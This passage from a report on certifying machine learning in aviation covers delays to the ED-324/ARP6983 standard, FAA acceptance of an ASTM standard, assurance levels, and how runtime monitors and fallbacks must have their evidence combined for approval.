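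The main industry standard is also late. A joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on machine learning in aircraft since 2019. It opened a draft of its development standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides presented to the FAA that month gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed the end of 2026. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming.

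The FAA has issued initial guidance on AI, and in July 2026 Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* described both agencies as still working out how to adapt existing safety standards. The FAA would have to recognise a finished industry standard before it became acceptable evidence in the United States. It did this with an updated ASTM standard for smaller aeroplanes, which it accepted for 65 sections of its rules. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that the agency declined to accept some provisions on preventing departure from controlled flight for every aircraft, though manufacturers may propose other methods.

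That ASTM standard also includes an example of a usable pass mark. For some single-engine aeroplanes, a pilot using normal control inputs must be able to keep roll and heading changes within 20 degrees during a stall below 25,000 feet. A regulator could set a similar limit for an aircraft that switches to its fallback after a second fault, and a manufacturer could test against it.

Aviation software has assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance processes only up to level C, and only for selected uses such as recognising runway signs. A learned controller for an aircraft that could kill people if it crashed may need level A, which is why standards such as ASTM F3269 rely on the monitor and fallback for that assurance. A monitor that is itself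 a neural network has the same difficulty reaching level A. A manufacturer that wants approval soon should probably base the alarm on a physical model and use a learned detector as a second source of evidence.

Even when the monitor and the fallback have each been approved, someone has to combine the evidence for them. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that good results for one component do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly, and they list combining evidence as an open research problem. For example, a proof about the fallback may assume that the alarm comes within 0.3 seconds, but the monitor's tests may show that delay only for first faults. To use the proof and the tests together, the manufacturer has to measure the delay again for second and third faults, while the fallback is already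 flying the aircraft.
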